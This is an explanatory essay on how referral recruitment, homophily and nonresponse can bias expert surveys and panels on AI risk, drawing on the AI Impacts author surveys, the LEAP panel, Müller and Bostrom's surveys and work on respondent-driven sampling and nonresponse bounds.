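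Expert panels rarely go through enough waves of referrals for this to matter, because organisers usually ask for names once, invite those people and stop. Under the 80% rates, a panel of 20 concerned seeds and 20 first-wave recruits would be 90% concerned, since the seeds are also on the panel. After three waves of 20, the panel would still be 77% concerned.

Referrals skew a panel less when they supplement a large list. Only about 4% of the people LEAP's organisers identified were referrals, so they could not have changed the panel much unless they accepted invitations far more often than others. The risk is much greater for a small study that starts with a few of the organisers' acquaintances and recruits everyone else through them.

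### How divided are AI research communities?

Nobody has published the rates at which concerned and sceptical AI experts recommend each other. The closest evidence comes from records of who writes papers together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines two communities that both worry about AI. AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep advanced systems under control and prevent catastrophes, while AI ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as biased decisions.

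The researchers started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one of the two lists. They then labelled each author based on all of that author's papers. The network analysis covered the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, of whom 27% were labelled pure safety, 22% pure ethics, and 51% mixed.

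Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between people in the same category. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both, probably because it also counts ties between two mixed authors. If safety authors had chosen collaborators at random, and everyone had about the same number of collaborators, around 27% of their ties would have been with other safety authors. The difference between 27% and 73.5% suggests strong inbreeding homophily.

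However, part of that difference comes from how Roytburg and Miller label people. An author's label depends on the same papers that link them to their co-authors, so two people who wrote two safety papers together, and nothing else in the collection, automatically count as a same-category pair. Roytburg and Miller tested their results by shuffling the labels among authors, which shows that the pattern is not due to chance but doesn't remove this built-in similarity.

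The divide between safety and ethics authors also looks smaller when indirect ties are counted. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors they could connect through a chain of at most five co-authorship ties. They could connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. They could connect 23.6% of pairs within safety but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to each other. With chains of up to seven ties, cross-group and same-group pairs differed by only one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Direct ties matter most for a referral panel that stops after one wave, and the two groups are most clearly separated in those ties.

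A few people connect the safety and ethics communities. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest paths between authors in the two groups. The figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration arises because a few researchers have very many co-authors. Still, a referral chain is more likely to cross between the communities if some of these people take part, and organisers can identify them from publication records before choosing seeds.

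Co-authorship records can show which researchers have worked together, and so who is likely to know whom, but not whom a researcher would recommend for a panel. One safety researcher might gladly suggest a prominent critic whose work they know well but with whom they have never written a paper, while another might know plenty of critics and recommend only friends. *Estimation and correction of bias in network simulations*, which modelled referral studies of hard-to-reach groups, found that when people prefer to recruit others like themselves, recruitment records may exaggerate the network's homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected. Referrals can therefore be more one-sided than the referrer's full circle of acquaintances.

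The categories don't match opinions about catastrophe either. Someone who works on AI safety may think extinction is very unlikely, and someone who studies bias in hiring software may be deeply worried about it. The data also leave out many of the policy specialists and company staff organisers try to reach through referrals, because those people don't publish at the twelve conferences.

### The institutions behind the AI safety network

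The AI safety community's institutions help explain why its members know each other. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied four of the community's activities: web forums and career advising, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A student might join a reading group, find a job through the community's career advice, and discuss research on its forums, meeting many people who had followed the same path. McPherson and colleagues report that homophily is stronger among people who are connected in several ways at once, as these people are.

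Ahmed and colleagues also describe members of the community as spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations. This spread makes it harder to choose varied seeds. Organisers who start with one person from each type of organisation may believe they have covered three separate networks, when all three went through the same career programme and recommend the same colleagues.

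Other writers also describe the AI safety community as close-knit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues' observations that the community relies on trust and reputation and that its members risk coming to think alike. People also rely on trust and reputation when they recommend a colleague. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that AI safety fellowships reflect the field's "methodological insularity". That criticism is about research methods rather than opinions on risk, but it is a reason for caution when a survey recruits most of its safety researchers from one fellowship, as Field's did.

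This work is mostly descriptive. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure how often members recommend each other, or compare the community with others. Homophily is very common, so machine learning professors who dismiss catastrophic risk presumably have their own circles too. A panel recruited through a few such professors would also be skewed, but toward dismissing the risk.

### Varied seeds, caps and quotas

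The simplest remedy is to start with people who disagree. If half of the first people recruited are concerned and half are sceptical, and both groups refer like-minded people 80% of the time, every wave of referrals is evenly split. This suits a panel that aims to cover the main positions.

Referrals can distort a panel even when its seeds match the field. Suppose the organisers somehow know that 30% of the field is concerned and choose their seeds in that proportion. If both groups again make 80% of their referrals to like-minded people, the first wave would be 38% concerned and the second 43%. The concerned share would grow because the sceptical majority names more concerned experts than the concerned minority names sceptics.

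A cap on the number of names per person prevents one enthusiast from filling the panel. Suppose five of ten seeds are concerned and five are sceptical, and each suggests two people except for one concerned seed, who suggests 20. At the 80% rates, about 64% of the names would be concerned. If the organisers accepted no more than three names from anyone, this would fall to 51%. A cap also moves recruitment further from the seeds, because the organisers need more waves of referrals to find the same number of people. Referral studies in public health use limits for this reason. *Comparison of Respondent Driven Sampling Estimators to Determine HIV Prevalence* explains that limiting how many people each participant recruits, together with paying participants to recruit, helps drive recruitment deeper into a population.

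But a cap doesn't change whom people prefer to recommend. If all ten seeds were concerned, 80% of the people they named would be concerned, with or without a cap. A cap could also exclude the people the organisers wanted referrals to find, such as a fourth and fifth specialist in testing models for dangerous biological knowledge whom only one panelist knows.

Organisers can instead set quotas, for example by reserving half the seats for sceptics and asking for more names until those seats are filled. This lets them control the mix of views on the panel, but someone has to classify people's views before inviting them. Quotas by employer or discipline are easier to apply because that information is public. However, they control the mix of views only as far as views vary with employer or discipline, and the AI safety community's spread across employers suggests that organisers shouldn't rely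 on that link.

### Asking for people who disagree

Murphy and colleagues, who organised LEAP, tried to counter homophily by asking respondents to name two people they expected to largely agree with and two they expected to largely disagree with. They also left space for more suggestions.

In the two-group model, people who follow this request name someone who shares their view exactly half the time. Ten concerned seeds would suggest 20 concerned experts and 20 sceptics, and so would ten sceptical seeds. The first wave would be evenly split in either case, so homophily no longer affects the balance of opinion, and the organisers don't need several waves to correct for one-sided seeds.

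However, the balance of views among the names does not tend towards the balance in the field. If only 10% of the field were sceptical, sceptics would still make up half the names, five times their share of the field. The request is therefore suitable for finding people who can argue each position well, but not for estimating how many experts hold it.

Extra suggestions weaken the effect of asking for an even split. If each concerned seed divides the four requested places evenly, then adds two more people, and 80% of those additions are concerned, 60% of all nominees will be concerned. Organisers who want an even split could leave out the space for extra names or keep those names on a separate list.

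The method also works only if the people named accept. Suppose concerned seeds suggest 50 concerned experts and 50 sceptics, and 40% of the concerned experts accept but only 10% of the sceptics do. The panel gains 20 concerned experts and 5 sceptics, so 80% of the recruits are concerned, the same share as with no special request. To seat equal numbers, the organisers would have to invite four sceptics for every concerned expert. Such a gap in acceptance rates is plausible, since people who think AI risk is exaggerated may see little point in spending hours on a study of it. LEAP's respondents were more likely than its invitees to have ties to effective altruism.

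People asked to name someone they disagree with may also interpret disagreement differently from the organisers. Two experts who both expect a catastrophe might name each other because they disagree about whether it will come in five years or twenty. The organisers could avoid this by specifying the subject of the disagreement, such as whether the chance of extinction this century is above or below 1%. Even then, respondents may misjudge what their colleagues think, or know the other side only through its most famous members.

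LEAP's weighting is another safeguard. Its organisers weighted answers so that respondents matched their initial list on traits including ties to effective altruism, and they did not count referred people when setting those targets. If referrals had brought in many more people with such ties, the weighting would have reduced that group's influence. It could not correct for differences within the group, such as referred members being more worried than the rest.

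### Respondent-driven sampling

Public health researchers have a more ambitious solution. They let participants refer others, then correct mathematically for the bias this introduces. Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, developed this method for hidden populations, whose members may face a threat if they identify themselves publicly. Researchers have used it to study people who inject drugs, for example. Like these populations, AI risk experts have no membership list, though most don't mind being known as experts.

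The researchers choose a few seeds and usually pay them both for taking part and for recruiting others. Each participant may normally recruit up to three people, who recruit others in turn. The researchers record who recruited whom, and ask each participant how many members of the population they know. People with many contacts are more likely to receive an invitation, so the researchers give each person a weight of one divided by their number of contacts. The estimated share of concerned experts would be:

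sum of the weights of concerned respondents ÷ sum of the weights of all respondents

The two-group model shows why weighting each person by 1 ÷ their number of contacts can correct this bias. Suppose a field has 200 concerned experts with 40 contacts each and 800 sceptics with 10 contacts each, so each group has 8,000 contacts in total. If a fifth of each group's contacts are in the other group, and people recruit at random from their contacts, a long referral chain settles at 50% concerned, although the true share is 20%. In a sample of 50 concerned experts and 50 sceptics, the concerned experts' weights add up to 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25, and the sceptics' weights to 50 ÷ 10, or 5. The estimated concerned share is therefore 1.25 ÷ 6.25, or 20%, which matches the true share.

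The correction depends on accurate contact numbers. If the concerned experts reported 20 contacts instead of 40, the estimate would rise to 33%. In *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics*, which covered 53 samples with 36,547 participants, Avery, Macpherson and colleagues (2021) found that people report their number of contacts imprecisely once they know more than 15 others. An AI researcher who attends large conferences may know hundreds of colleagues, and it isn't obvious whether to count someone they met once.

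The method also needs long recruitment chains, which a small panel can't provide. In *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, Goel and Salganik (2010) simulated studies with ten seeds, in which participants recruited an average of 1.5 people each. At that rate, a study reaches 500 people in about eight waves, but a panel of 40 would fill up in the second. With concerned seeds and the 80% rates from the model, that panel would still be about 80% concerned, and the weights could not remove the seeds' influence.

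Goel and Salganik list other assumptions of respondent-driven sampling that expert panels would break. People must recruit at random from their contacts, whereas experts are supposed to recommend well-qualified colleagues. Everyone recruited must take part. Contacts must be mutual, but a doctoral student may know of a famous professor who has never heard of the student. According to *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling*, it is unclear how often even health studies meet the method's conditions, because many don't report enough information to tell.

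Goel and Salganik tested what happens when all the assumptions hold. They simulated 10,000 studies of 500 participants on each of 85 real networks for which they knew everyone's contacts and traits, then compared the estimates with the truth. One network covered 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, including sex workers and people who injected drugs, and the other 84 were friendship networks from American schools. The estimates were almost exactly right on average, but individual studies often missed by a wide margin. The variance of the estimates was typically five to ten times that of a simple random sample of the same size. In the Colorado Springs network, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about half the time.

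Referrals can bring in like-minded people because networks contain bottlenecks, where few ties connect one group to another. A referral chain that stays on one side of a bottleneck finds too many people from that side, while one that crosses early finds too few. Goel and Salganik (2009) point out that a bottleneck can also distort estimates of other traits. For example, a divide between racial groups may make estimates of the gender balance worse. In AI, having few ties between the safety and ethics communities could likewise distort an estimate of how many experts work in industry.

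Weighting made little difference to accuracy for most traits in these simulations, because people with many contacts were not much more likely to have the trait than people with few. It helped more where the trait was related to the number of contacts, as it might be in AI risk if the best-connected experts are also the most concerned. But weighting cannot make up for a small sample. If the variance were five to ten times that of a random sample of the same size, a panel of 60 people recruited through referrals would give about as much information as a random sample of 6 to 12. If half of the panel were concerned, the margin of error would be roughly plus or minus 30 to 40 percentage points.

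## Who declines an invitation?

Most of the experts invited don't take part, however organisers find them. The 2023 author survey got answers from 15% of the machine learning authors with working email addresses, and about 7% of the people on LEAP's full list joined its panel. If the people who don't take part think about AI risk much as the participants do, the study only loses precision. But some people decline or ignore the invitation because of what they think, so their views are missing from the results.

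### Silence, refusals and abandoned forms

An invitation may never arrive. If it does, the invitee may decline, not reply, or open the questionnaire and give up. It helps to separate these outcomes because they have different causes. An address often fails because someone has changed jobs, which has little to do with their opinion of AI risk, whereas someone who leaves after reading the questions may object to them.

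The counts that Grace and colleagues published for the 2023 survey make most of this separation possible:

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| The invitation bounced or failed | 1,607 |
| The invitation went through, but the person never opened the questionnaire | 15,189 |
| The person opened the questionnaire but answered nothing | 492 |
| The person answered something but didn't finish | About 140 |
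| The person finished | About 2,640 |

Three-quarters of the people on the list never opened the questionnaire. Some will have decided against taking part, some will have meant to reply later, and some will have missed the invitation because a spam filter caught it. The published counts don't list refusals, so anyone who wrote back to decline is probably counted with those who never opened the questionnaire.

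Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of their methods, that if many researchers objected to questions about extinction, more would have quit on reaching them, since the invitation had not mentioned the subject. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even the most-skipped question, about when AI could do the job of an AI researcher, got answers from 90%.

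These figures leave little room for distortion from skipped questions, but they are weaker evidence about people who never started. Respondents received $50, so someone who disliked the questions still had a reason to continue. Nobody knows why the 492 people who looked at the survey and left did so. They could see up to three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Grace thinks many left before reaching that page.

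A survey's response rate can overstate how many people gave usable forecasts. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress* that 524 of the 2,652 authors they contacted in 2019 responded, or 20%. Of those 524, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions, and the team excluded another 14 whose answers were unusable, leaving forecasts from 296 people, or 11% of those contacted. Some of the 214 may never have seen the questions, because a technical error removed some questions from part of the sample's surveys and the team sent a corrected version only months later.

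Longer-running panels can also lose people between surveys. According to Murphy and colleagues, 23% fewer experts completed LEAP's second survey than its first, but the number fell by only another 4% for the third. Most of those who found the work too much seem to have stopped after one survey.

### Reasons for declining

Lack of time is the most obvious reason for declining. The author surveys take about 15 minutes, while the median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each monthly survey. But Grace concedes that someone who says they have no time might have found some if the subject had worried them more.

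Staff at AI companies have responded at much lower rates than academics. They may need permission to discuss their work, or worry about revealing something confidential. Well-paid engineers may also find the payment less tempting. None of these surveys measured how often employers' rules stopped people from answering.

Some people decline because they object to the questions themselves. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about when machines would match humans in most professions and what would follow. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, replied to his invitation, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that even drawing up the questions was a waste of time. A refusal like this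 removes a strong and well-known opinion from the results, and better answer options would not have persuaded him to take part.

Other people distrust the sponsor or dislike how others might use the findings. In the 2024 author survey, AI Impacts gave people a link where they could explain why they were declining. Only 12 of tens of thousands did so. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common such objections are. People with a grievance are probably more likely than others to use such a link, but some objectors may have found it easier to say they were too busy.

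Unusual interest in the subject makes people more likely to accept. Grace says that people who work on existential risk from AI often know about the author surveys and are enthusiastic about them, and that a handful have written to check that their colleagues were invited. Few sceptics would probably do the same.

### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Response rates in the author surveys fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023. The rate for 2024 may be much lower. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* had "tens of thousands" of non-respondents. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,580 who answered were fewer than 8% of invitees.

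Low response rates are normal for large surveys. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitees was around 10%. The University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers had a rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts. The 2023 survey therefore did well for its size, but organisers can only learn who is missing by looking up the people who didn't answer.

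After the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues collected public information, such as academic web pages and Google Scholar profiles, on 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 non-respondents. (Elsewhere they count only 352 respondents and don't explain the difference.) The two groups had earned their first degrees in much the same regions. But respondents averaged 2,740 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for non-respondents. Women made up 5.4% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents.

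Grace and colleagues call these differences small, which is fair for region but understates the others. Respondents had about 40% fewer citations. The gap is about as large on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme values, so a few highly cited researchers don't fully explain it. The figures for women imply that about 13% of the women invited responded, compared with 21% of all invitees.

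In 2019, Zhang and colleagues again found that respondents had a lower h-index than non-respondents. Respondents were also more likely to work in academia. Men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents. The team concluded that there was no evidence of worrying response bias.

The 2023 comparison covered 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Grace and colleagues expressed each group's response rate as a percentage of the overall rate, which was 15%:

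| Group | Compared with the overall rate | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% | 9% |
| Women | 66% | 10% |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% | 13% |

In all three surveys, better-cited researchers were less likely to respond, and in the two later surveys, people in industry were too. The results therefore overrepresent academics who are less established than the average author on the list. One would expect this if time and money drive most of the decisions, since $50 for a quarter of an hour means more to a doctoral student than to the head of a company laboratory.

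The comparisons cover only traits that organisers can find on the web, such as an author's employer and year of graduation. Authors' web pages rarely state their views on extinction risk. To get closer to opinions, Grace points to the tenth of respondents who had thought "a great deal" about the effects of very advanced AI. People who work professionally on existential risk would almost certainly choose that answer, so they can't make up much more than a tenth of the respondents. That upper limit is useful, but it doesn't show how over-represented they are, because nobody knows what the non-respondents would have said.

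In an online discussion of the 2023 *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter argued that the measured differences in response rates were reassuring. The largest were around 1.5 to one, and the commenter would have been surprised if people's views on risk had doubled their chance of answering. That's a reasonable guess for a survey whose invitation hid the subject, but LEAP's records suggest a larger effect.

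### Who joined LEAP

Murphy and colleagues compared the people on LEAP's initial list with those who answered its first survey:

| Characteristic | Initial list | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with effective altruism | 14% | 28% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% |

The share of people with ties to effective altruism was twice as high among respondents as on the initial list. If all the respondents had come from that list, people with such ties would have been about 2.4 times as likely to take part as people without them. By the same calculation, staff of top AI labs would have been about 40% as likely to take part as everyone else.

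These ratios are approximate because some respondents were added to the list later or came through referrals, which could have changed the mix. The organisers also defined affiliation broadly, counting anyone whose employer had ever had funding ties to the movement, anyone who worked on AI safety or catastrophic risk, and anyone who described themselves as close to the movement. If the organisers learned how some people described themselves only after those people had enrolled, part of the doubling would reflect better information about respondents, but this probably doesn't explain all of it.

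As in the author surveys, the most prominent people were somewhat less likely to join. The top-cited computer scientists who responded averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for those invited. Murphy and colleagues see no clear difference in prominence between the two groups, and at such high citation counts the difference may be small.

Participation also varied by field. The table divides the number of people who completed at least one survey by the number on the full list, including the later additions:

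| Field in which the organisers found the person | On the full list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Policy researchers were about three times as likely to take part as industry staff. Forecasting the effects of AI is close to the work that people at think tanks already do, and a panel lets them record their views where policymakers might read them. Engineers at AI companies benefit less from taking part and may face greater risks.

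The organisers later reassigned some panelists according to their current employer, so they count 76 industry experts in their final results instead of 57. Some of the 76 came from other lists, so dividing 76 by the 1,640 people on the industry list, which gives 4.6%, does not give that list's participation rate. The shares in the table are only approximate response rates, because the published list sizes don't show how many invitations failed to arrive.

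### Pressing people who had not answered

Researchers can look up non-respondents' jobs and citations. They can learn non-respondents' opinions only by getting some of them to answer after all, as Müller and Bostrom tried to do.

Their response rates varied enormously between the four groups:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
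| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% |

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the people in those groups knew who was writing to them. Attendees of the general intelligence conferences also had a professional interest in the subject and received the questionnaire about ten days after hearing it announced at the meeting. They made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. They also gave the highest average probability of an existential catastrophe, 24%, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors, so their large share of the answers raised the combined average, which was 18%.

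Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought human-level AI was unlikely or a confused idea would be less inclined to respond. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and sent them personal emails urging them to respond and explaining that their answers would help to measure this bias. Three of the 28 then responded.

The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than that group's average and median. The one from the philosophy conference expected it earlier than that group's average but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for their worry, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

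Another weakness of the follow-up is that the 25 people who still didn't answer are the ones who matter most. Those who give in to a polite request may resemble the original respondents more than they resemble someone like Dreyfus. A larger follow-up would have the same problem unless most of those approached agreed to answer. Choosing non-respondents at random was still a good idea, because the three extra answers would have meant even less if the organisers had approached only people they expected to cooperate.

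### How organisers try to change who accepts

Organisers decide what to tell invitees about the study, what to offer them for taking part and how often to contact them. Each of these choices appeals more to some people than to others.

**Hiding the topic.** The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals, and the 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress". The opening page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) described the questions as being about progress in artificial intelligence and taking around 15 minutes, and did not mention risk. A vague invitation gives worried researchers less reason to accept eagerly and sceptics less reason to decline. It may still appeal most to people who enjoy speculating about the technology's future.

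The concealment was also incomplete, because the 2023 emails named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys. A curious or well-informed recipient could work out what the survey would ask about. Grace replies that the linked pages did not emphasise extinction and that few people in a worldwide sample would recognise the names.

Müller and Bostrom were less discreet. They invented a neutral term, "high-level machine intelligence", to avoid phrases that people associated with particular camps. But they told the most-cited authors in their letter that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle included the word "Dangers". This gave invitees who considered superintelligence a fantasy a good reason to decline, though they also had a reason to answer, because the letter urged people to respond even if they thought the exercise "futile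 or misguided".

Hiding the topic is harder when organisers need specialists, because a virologist who receives a vague message about the future of AI will reasonably assume it was meant for someone else.

In 2022, Grace tried invitations with no logo and with different combinations of logos, including those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about advanced AI. All versions got response rates of 8 to 9% before reminders. Grace doesn't present this as a careful experiment, since the batches were small and other parts of the message changed too. Even in a careful experiment, equal response rates wouldn't show that logos have no effect on the results, because a logo could attract ten worried researchers and repel ten sceptics.

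**Paying people.** Money gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to answer, which is its main advantage over appeals to the importance of AI risk. The $50 offered in 2023 was nearly $190 an hour for the median respondent. LEAP offers experts $2,000 a year for about 12 surveys, or $167 each, roughly $230 an hour at the median time recorded. It also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations, which probably appeal to people who like forecasting and expect to be good at it.

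The same payment appeals most to students and to researchers in countries with lower salaries, and least to senior company staff, who were already the hardest to recruit. In 2023, the payment service could not send rewards to everyone, and people in some countries could only direct the money to charity. Grace suggests offering some invitees much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents give different answers. Different answers would be direct evidence of the views held by people who would not take part for an ordinary payment.

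Reminders take little effort and seem to work well. In 2022, the response rate rose from 8 to 9% to about 17% after several reminders. In 2023, most invitees received an advance notice, an invitation and four reminders within two weeks. Reminders bring in people who are busy or forgetful but have no objection to the survey. They do little to persuade people who have already decided against it, and may annoy them. The 2023 survey closed nine days after most invitations went out, so anyone on a long holiday or working towards a deadline could have missed it.

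People are more likely to answer someone they know, as Müller and Bostrom's conference groups suggest, although those groups were also unusually interested in the subject. Personal contact is probably the best way to reach a scarce specialist or a senior figure who ignores mass emails. But it favours the organisers' own acquaintances, and a personal message from a stranger may get few replies, as when only three of 28 people answered. Sceptics are more likely to trust an invitation from a fellow sceptic, so a team whose members disagree about AI risk has an advantage that a larger payment might not provide.

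## How far can refusals change a result?

People with ties to effective altruism were more than twice as likely as other invitees to join LEAP. Whether this distorted the panel's forecasts depends on how differently the two groups answer. Organisers can calculate the distortion under various assumptions and try to remove it by weighting, but both require guessing how people who never replied would have answered.

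### Calculating nonresponse bias

The simplest formula compares the people who answered with those who didn't:

Nonresponse bias = share who didn't answer × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

The 1,000 authors in the invented survey would have averaged 6% if all had answered, but the 150 who finished averaged 10%. The other 850 would therefore have averaged about 5.3%, so the bias is 0.85 × (10 − 5.3), or four percentage points. In a real survey, the organisers know every number in this calculation except the non-respondents' average. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, stress that the survey data contain no information about this number. Any single estimate of the bias therefore rests on an assumption that the data can't test.

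Another formula describes how the bias arises. It gives each invitee a response propensity, meaning their probability of answering:

Nonresponse bias = covariance of propensity and answer ÷ average propensity

The covariance is positive if people who are more likely to respond also tend to give higher answers, and zero if the two are unrelated.

In LEAP, for example, people with EA ties were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else when referrals are excluded. The table assumes an overall response rate of 10% and uses a hypothetical average risk estimate for each group.

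| | With EA ties | Without EA ties | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of invitees | 14% | 86% | 100% |
| Response propensity | 20% | 8.4% | 10% |
| Share of respondents | 28% | 72% | 100% |
| Average risk estimate | 20% | 5% | 7.1% among invitees, 9.2% among respondents |

Multiplying propensity by answer in each group and averaging across all invitees gives 0.92. Subtracting the average propensity times the average answer (0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71) leaves a covariance of 0.21. Dividing that by the average propensity, 0.1, gives a bias of 2.1 percentage points, the difference between 9.2% and 7.1%.

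When only two groups matter, the bias is the change in one group's share times the gap between the groups' averages, here 0.14 × 15. A group that is unusually reluctant to respond therefore causes little bias if it is small or if its average is close to the other group's. In the 2023 author survey, women were about a third less common among respondents than among non-respondents, but this would have lowered their share only from roughly 10% of all authors to 7% of respondents. Even if women's average estimate were ten points below men's, the bias would be about a third of a point.

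Grace and colleagues also found that most of the traits they had compared had no statistically significant relation to beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive or how it would turn out, although women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Industry staff could therefore be badly under-represented without much effect on those answers, provided that those who responded were typical of those who didn't.

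Refusals can change the average without changing the median. If everyone in the LEAP example gave exactly their group's figure, the median would be 5% among both invitees and respondents, because people with EA ties are a minority of each. Real answers vary within each group, so refusals would usually move a real median somewhat.

### Why a low response rate doesn't prove bias

If half of LEAP's invitees had answered instead of a tenth, and those with EA ties had still been 2.4 times as likely to answer, all the invitees with EA ties would have responded, along with 42% of the others. Among respondents, 28% would still have EA ties and the average would still be 9.2%, so a response rate five times as high would leave the same bias. If the 10% who answered were a random selection, there would be no systematic bias.

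Studies of actual surveys support this. The US National Academies cite a 2008 compilation by Groves and Peytcheva of 59 specialised studies, which found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and bias. Organisers therefore can't count on reducing bias simply by spending more effort and money on getting replies. *Issues Facing the Field* (2008) likewise calls nonresponse rates poor indicators of error, though it notes that researchers and the public have learned to treat response rates as a mark of quality.

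Despite this evidence, a 15% response rate may still bias a result. Researchers can measure bias only where they have some information about non-respondents, and nobody has records of what non-respondents think about AI risk. The correlation also describes surveys in general, so a particular survey with a low response rate may have a large bias. In the online discussion of the 2023 author survey, a critic pointed out that several leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%. Meeting that threshold limits how large the bias can be, though it doesn't show whether there is any.

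### The widest possible error

Horowitz and Manski calculate the most that refusals can change a result by assuming nothing about the people who didn't answer. Suppose 15% of invitees respond and 40% of the respondents hold some view. Those respondents make up 6% of all invitees (0.15 × 40%). The true share is therefore 6% if none of the non-respondents hold the view, and 91% (6% + 85%) if all of them do. The gap between these bounds always equals the nonresponse rate, here 85 percentage points.

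The method is more informative when most people answer. Horowitz and Manski apply it to a long-running American survey of young people, whose organisers sought a random sample of 6,812 in 1979. In 1991, the organisers knew the employment status of 5,556 of these people, and 78% of those 5,556 had a job. With 18% of the answers missing, the true employment rate had to be between 64% and 82%.

Sampling error is small by comparison. With 661 people answering one of the extinction questions in 2023, a share of 40% has a margin of error of about four points. News reports that quote such a margin leave out the larger uncertainty, because the margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not the effect of refusals.

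The worst case is even worse for medians. If more than half of the invitees don't respond, the median across all invitees could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the nonrespondents could all have given the same answer. Both LEAP and the recent author surveys had response rates far below half, so without further assumptions, their medians don't narrow the range of what the typical invitee might think.

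Many researchers find these bounds too cautious to be useful, because they allow for patterns of refusal that hardly anyone would find plausible. Horowitz and Manski defend them as a starting point that people with different assumptions can all accept. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey used the same approach in 1954 to assess the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, where refusals were also a concern.

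### How strong would the selection have to be?

For a view held by 40% of respondents to be held by only 6% of invitees, everyone who held it would have had to respond, compared with about one in ten of the others. We can use odds to calculate the effect of weaker selection. A share of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing those odds by the selection ratio, which is how many times as likely holders of the view were to respond as non-holders, gives the odds among all invitees.

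| Holders of the view, compared with others, were | Share of all invitees who hold it |
|---|---|
| A third as likely to respond | 67% |
| Half as likely | 57% |
| Two-thirds as likely | 50% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 18% |
| Ten times as likely | 6% |

The commenter who defended the 2023 survey in the online discussion thought a ratio of three, or even two, was implausible. One reason was that the measured differences between groups were at most about 1.5 to one. Another was that if an attitude so indirectly connected to the survey could double someone's chance of responding, many other attitudes and traits presumably could too, and it is hard to see how so many large effects could coexist. The commenter therefore thought the 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

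The critic replied that it was impossible to rule out bias, because there were good reasons to expect it and the response rate was 15%. The critic's evidence that researchers worry less than the survey suggests came from conversations with two computer science professors, whose acquaintances are not a random sample either.

Some of the other evidence suggests that the defender's benchmark is too low. Industry staff responded at a little over 60% of the overall rate, which includes their own responses. If they made up 30% of invitees (an invented figure), everyone else was nearly twice as likely to respond. The ratio for EA ties in LEAP was 2.4. In Müller and Bostrom's surveys, the more worried attendees of the general intelligence conferences responded at 2.2 times the rate of the most-cited authors, though personal contact probably explains part of that gap.

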